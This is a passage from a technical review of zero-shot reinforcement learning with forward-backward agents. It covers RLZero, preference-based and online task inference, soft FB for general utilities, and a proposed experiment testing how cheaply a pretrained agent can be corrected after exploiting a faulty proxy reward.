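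Setting the machine's limits before training while leaving the task open seems sensible, because a new task still doesn't require new training. But it weakens the claim that the designer can postpone judgements about behaviour until the task is known, since some must be made early and changing them means training again. Wang and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight high-end processors to train their model, so correcting a mistake in a penalty or the motion data would still take a lot of computation.

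## Tasks given by preferences, language or trial, and the test of a corrected reward

Most tests of zero-shot agents use the same formula as both the instruction and the measure of success, so they can't reveal misspecification. A few studies instead specify the task with a sentence, comparisons between clips of behaviour, or ratings that the agent receives as it acts. The designer then doesn't have to write a formula, but the system must still convert the person's input into a task vector, and that conversion can introduce errors.

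### From a sentence to a video to a policy

RLZero, the system that Sikchi and colleagues built to follow written instructions, works in three steps:

1. *Imagine.* A generator turns an instruction, such as "do lunges", into a short video of the agent's body carrying it out.
2. *Project.* For each frame, the system finds the most similar image in the agent's reward-free data and looks up the state recorded with it. It compares several consecutive frames at a time, because a single image doesn't show how fast a body is moving.
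3. *Imitate.* The system averages the features of those states to get a task vector, and a pretrained FB agent follows the policy for that vector.

The video generator comes from GenRL, an earlier system that also turns instructions into videos. GenRL then uses a one-step model to train a new policy for each instruction, whereas RLZero does no training after it receives an instruction.

Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 instructions for four simulated bodies, with five runs of each instruction. For comparison, they trained ordinary agents on a reward that measured how well images or videos of the agent matched the text. They used one of these agents as a reference and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each method followed the instruction better than the reference. RLZero won 83.2% of its comparisons, and the best of the other methods won 51.2%. RLZero did worst at keeping still, winning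 only two of five comparisons when the quadruped had to lie still and two of five when the cheetah had to lie down.

No people judged the behaviour. The researchers also left out instructions that the generator couldn't turn into a faithful video, such as one asking for a walker that kicks. RLZero would presumably do worse on an unfiltered list.

The first version of the paper argues that RLZero isn't prone to reward hacking, because matching the video "specifies the task completely and accurately". The third step makes this doubtful. Averaging FB's features over the video produces the same task vector as supplying the reward

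$$r(s) = \frac{\rho_{\text{video}}(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

where $\rho_{\text{video}}(s)$ is the share of the video spent in state $s$ and $\rho(s)$ is that state's share of the training data. Suppose the cleaning robot could move freely between its two rooms, and a video shows it spending three-quarters of its time in room L and the rest in room R. If half the training data comes from each room, the reward is 1.5 in L and 0.5 in R. A robot that maximises this reward stays in L all the time, which is not what the video shows. The average also discards the order of events, so a video of a robot filling a bucket and then emptying it gives the same task vector as one of a robot emptying the bucket first.

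The new proxy is the video together with the images matched to it. Matching can fail even when the video is right. Sikchi and colleagues found that it sometimes picked images because their backgrounds were similar, or confused the walker's head with its legs, which look almost the same. But a user can check both the video and the matched images before the agent moves, much as ReQueST lets a person judge simulated behaviour. When the researchers skipped the video and trained a small network to produce the task vector directly, the user had no video or matched images to check, and RLZero's win rate on the walker fell from 91.4% to 65.7%.

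A user can also supply a video. The researchers had a simulated human figure imitate ten clips from YouTube and AI video tools. In 80% of comparisons, GPT-4o rated RLZero's imitation above that of SMODICE, which trains a new model for each clip. But a video shows only what to do. If the designer of the cleaning robot films someone tidying room L, the film doesn't show how bad it would be to spill dust in room R.

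### Choosing between clips

It is often easier to say which of two clips is better than to give either a number. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, used such comparisons to find a task vector for a pretrained FB agent. The usual approach first learns a reward from the comparisons, on the assumption that people are more likely to prefer a clip the more total reward it contains. Yang and colleagues skip the separate reward model. They describe each clip by the average of the backward function $B$ over its states, and search for the $z$ that minimises

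$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp(z^{\top}b^{+})}{\exp(z^{\top}b^{+})+\exp(z^{\top}b^{-})}\right]$$

where $b^{+}$ describes the preferred clip and $b^{-}$ the other one. This moves $z$ towards the features of preferred clips and away from those of rejected ones.

For the cleaning robot, a clip from room L has the description (1, 0) and a clip from room R has (0, 1). If a person prefers the clip from L, the best task vector of length 1 is about (0.71, −0.71), and the robot turns left. The person did not have to choose a penalty for spilling. But if the clip from R shows the robot collecting dust and ends before any spills, the person may well prefer that clip.

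The main experiments used 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips. A program chose the better clip in each pair by comparing true returns, so the labels were much more consistent than a person's would be. The table gives average returns, with a maximum of about 1,000. Yang and colleagues tested their method with the search alone and with further training of the FB networks on each task. The last column shows FB with a task vector computed from 10,000 true rewards.

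| Body | Best earlier preference method | Search only | Search and further training | FB with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 | 386 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| Point in a maze | 337 | 69 | 571 | 399 |

The search alone beat the earlier methods on the three bodies that walk or run, but it failed in the maze. On the cheetah and quadruped it also beat FB with true rewards. The comparison is uneven, because 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips can cover 800,000 steps. The result may also mean that FB's usual average often selects a poor policy, a weakness that the task-vector adjustment by Tu and colleagues also addresses. When Yang and colleagues limited the clips to a total of 10,000 steps, the version with further training still beat FB with true rewards on every body except the walker.

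Fewer comparisons were often enough. On the quadruped, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%, and the method still outperformed the earlier ones when 20% of the labels were wrong. These results all come from the version with further training, which isn't zero-shot.

Real people supplied the labels for three robot-arm and robot-hand tests. With 200 labelled pairs, the agent pressed a button in 71% of trials, about the same as the best earlier method (70%). In the other two tests, with 100 pairs each, the agent had to turn a pen in a robot hand. It scored 70 on the first and 89 on the second, while an earlier method called DPPO scored 76 and 75.

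In the pen tests, 60% and 55% of the human preferences contradicted the benchmark's reward, so they agreed with it less often than random choices would. The agent still scored well, so much of its performance must have come from something else, presumably the recorded pen movements, because the researchers had added a term that makes the agent imitate them. Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise. People may also have been judging something the benchmark's reward doesn't measure, in which case that reward is the faulty proxy. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores, because they are calculated from the same reward.

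### Learning the reward by acting

Some rewards are available only where the agent actually goes, such as a person's reaction to what it has just done. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, designed a method called OpTI-BFM for this case. The agent starts with no information about the reward. At each step it chooses a task vector, acts, receives a reward, and updates its estimate $\hat{z}$ of the right vector by regression. It chooses the vector that maximises

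$$\psi(s_t,z)^{\top}\hat{z} + \beta\,\lVert\psi(s_t,z)\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

where $\psi(s_t,z)$ are the successor features of the policy for $z$. The first term is the return the agent expects from that policy. The second is a bonus for policies that would visit features the agent has few rewards for, and $V$ keeps track of which features it has already seen. The setting $\beta$ determines the size of the bonus.

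Suppose the cleaning robot starts at the junction each morning and a person rates its work. If it tries room R on the first day, it gets −1 per step. It knows nothing about room L, so it goes there on the second day, gets 0.8 per step, and returns to L from then on. It learns the true reward in two days without a formula, but it spills dust on the first day.

On 12 tasks with the walker, cheetah and quadruped, OpTI-BFM matched an FB agent that had 50,000 labelled states. It needed five episodes, or 5,000 steps, and the simulator gave it a reward at every step. A person rating one step per second would need about 83 minutes to rate 5,000 steps and almost 14 hours to rate 50,000 states.

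Rupf and colleagues also changed the reward during a run. The walker first learned to move at one speed, and then the target speed gradually rose or fell. The standard method adapted poorly because it gave old rewards as much weight as new ones. Giving old rewards less weight helped, but too little weight left the agent so uncertain that it could settle on poor behaviour. A designer who knows when they corrected a reward could avoid this trade-off by discarding the earlier rewards.

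If the features can express the reward and the agent has learned its successor features perfectly, a version that updates once per episode loses a total return over $n$ episodes that grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the average loss per episode is then about ten times smaller. If the features can't quite express the reward, the bound on the total loss gains a term proportional to $n$, so more ratings may never remove the remaining error.

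*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* describes a similar method, tested only on a grid of 81 squares. The agent needed 100 to 150 rewards to find the best policy, more than the 81 needed to label every square once. It explored only as far as its features could distinguish squares, and ignored the far corners of regions they treated as uniform. If a later reward depended on one of those corners, the agent would have no reason to explore it.

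In both methods, the source of the ratings is the new proxy. If the cleaning robot's dust sensor supplied the ratings, the agent would learn the same faulty reward, only faster.

### Goals that no reward can express

Some goals can't be written as an ordinary reward, even by a designer who knows exactly what they want. Suppose the cleaning robot starts at the junction each morning, both rooms need cleaning, and the designer wants it to pick a room at random with equal probability. If going left is worth $x$ and going right is worth $y$, a robot that goes left with probability $p$ earns $px + (1-p)y$ on average. If $x$ and $y$ differ, the best policy is to go to the room worth more every time. If they are equal, every value of $p$ is equally good. So no reward for being in either room makes an even split the only best policy.

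To handle such goals, *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) trains FB with a bonus for choosing actions at random. The direction of the task vector still determines what the agent pursues, and its length determines how consistently the agent pursues it. A length of 0 gives completely random actions, and a length close to 1 gives nearly the same behaviour as ordinary FB.

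The designer supplies a formula that scores the agent's whole pattern of visits, for instance by how evenly it covers the environment. The system draws 1,024 task vectors, predicts the visits each would produce, and keeps the one with the best score. A theorem shows that, with exact training and enough features, for any smooth formula of this kind some task vector comes as close as desired to the best possible score, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find that vector.

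In a simple world where the agent makes one move and stays where it lands, soft FB scored 0.90 for even exploration, compared with 0.37 for ordinary FB. On a task with a constraint, soft FB scored 0.65 and ordinary FB scored 0, but soft FB's results varied greatly and there were only three training runs. Both methods used a separate generative model to predict visits, and without it soft FB also scored 0 on the constrained task. The two methods did equally well on ordinary rewards.

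This could help with misspecification, because a limit can be easier to state than a penalty. A designer may know that the robot should spend at most 1% of its time spilling dust, but not what weight in a reward would achieve that. The formula and the predicted visits can still be wrong. Choosing the best of 1,024 predictions favours those whose errors make them look better than they are, just as planning with a model favours plans whose value is overestimated.

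### What a direct test would look like

The case for learning the environment first can be tested with a fairly simple experiment. Researchers would give a pretrained agent a faulty reward, observe the failure, correct the reward, and compare the agent's true return with that of an agent retrained on the corrected reward. They would also compare the time and cost of the two corrections. None of the studies described so far does all of this. A single search of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers since June 2025, also found none that does, but it could easily have missed one.

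Yang and colleagues come close to the first half. They gave the same pretrained FB agent a reward learned from preferences and then the true reward, on the walker's running and flipping tasks. The agent got much higher returns with the true reward, without further training. But the learned reward had failed because its values bunched together in the middle of the range, and that isn't clear evidence of reward hacking. They also didn't compare the agent with a retrained one or measure the time saved. Rupf and colleagues changed a reward partway through a run, but the first reward wasn't faulty.

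Pan and colleagues' traffic and epidemic simulations would suit the full experiment, because they already have faulty proxies and separate true rewards. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers collect reward-free data and pretrain an agent before choosing the proxies, so that they can't pick features to suit the corrections.
2. They give the agent a faulty proxy and check, against a reference policy, that it hacks the reward.
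3. They replace the proxy with the true reward and measure the agent's true return again.
4. They train ordinary agents on the true reward with the same data, some from scratch and some starting from the faulty policy.
5. They repeat the experiment with people who have never seen the true reward. One group revises the proxy while watching the pretrained agent, and the other while watching an ordinary agent that retrains after each revision. Both groups have the same total time.

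The third and fourth steps test whether the agent can use a correction known to be right. The fifth step tests whether faster feedback helps people find such a correction.

The test needs several controls. Recomputing the task vector from the same proxy and a fresh sample of states would show how much behaviour changes without any correction. Comparing the written reward with the one reconstructed from the task vector would show whether the encoding preserved the correction. Some corrections should be small penalties or depend on details that matter little to ordinary movement, because FB is most likely to lose corrections of these kinds. The researchers should also train a new, stronger agent on each person's final reward, in case the pretrained agent was too weak to exploit that reward's faults.

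| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The pretrained agent never hacks the proxy | It may be too weak to find the fault, so the test says little about correction |
| With the true reward, it does about as well as the retrained agents | Known errors are cheap to correct |
| It improves much less than the retrained agents | The encoding lost the correction, or the agent has no good policy for it |
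| People revise more often with the pretrained agent but end with no better a reward | Retraining time was not what held them back |
| People end with a better reward, and it also works for the stronger agent | Cheap revision helps people specify what they want |
| Their reward works only for the pretrained agent | They tuned the reward to that agent's weaknesses |

In Booth and colleagues' grid-world study, 47% of participants submitted a reward that worked in every layout. An experiment would need about 92 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 47% to 67% at the usual 5% significance level.

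The cost comparison has to include pretraining. If pretraining takes $C$ hours, each new reward takes $c$ hours with the pretrained agent, and retraining takes $R$ hours, the pretrained agent saves computing time after

$$n > \frac{C}{R-c}$$

rewards, provided $c$ is smaller than $R$. On the four walker tasks, Yang and colleagues' pretraining took 18.5 hours, and the further training took an average of 12.5 hours per task. OPRL, the best of the earlier methods on the walker, took 11 hours per task, including training its reward model. With the full further training, the pretrained agent would therefore never save time, although it scored far higher and passed the strongest earlier method after about an hour of that training. If the search for a task vector takes almost no time and is good enough alone, pretraining would pay for itself by the second reward.
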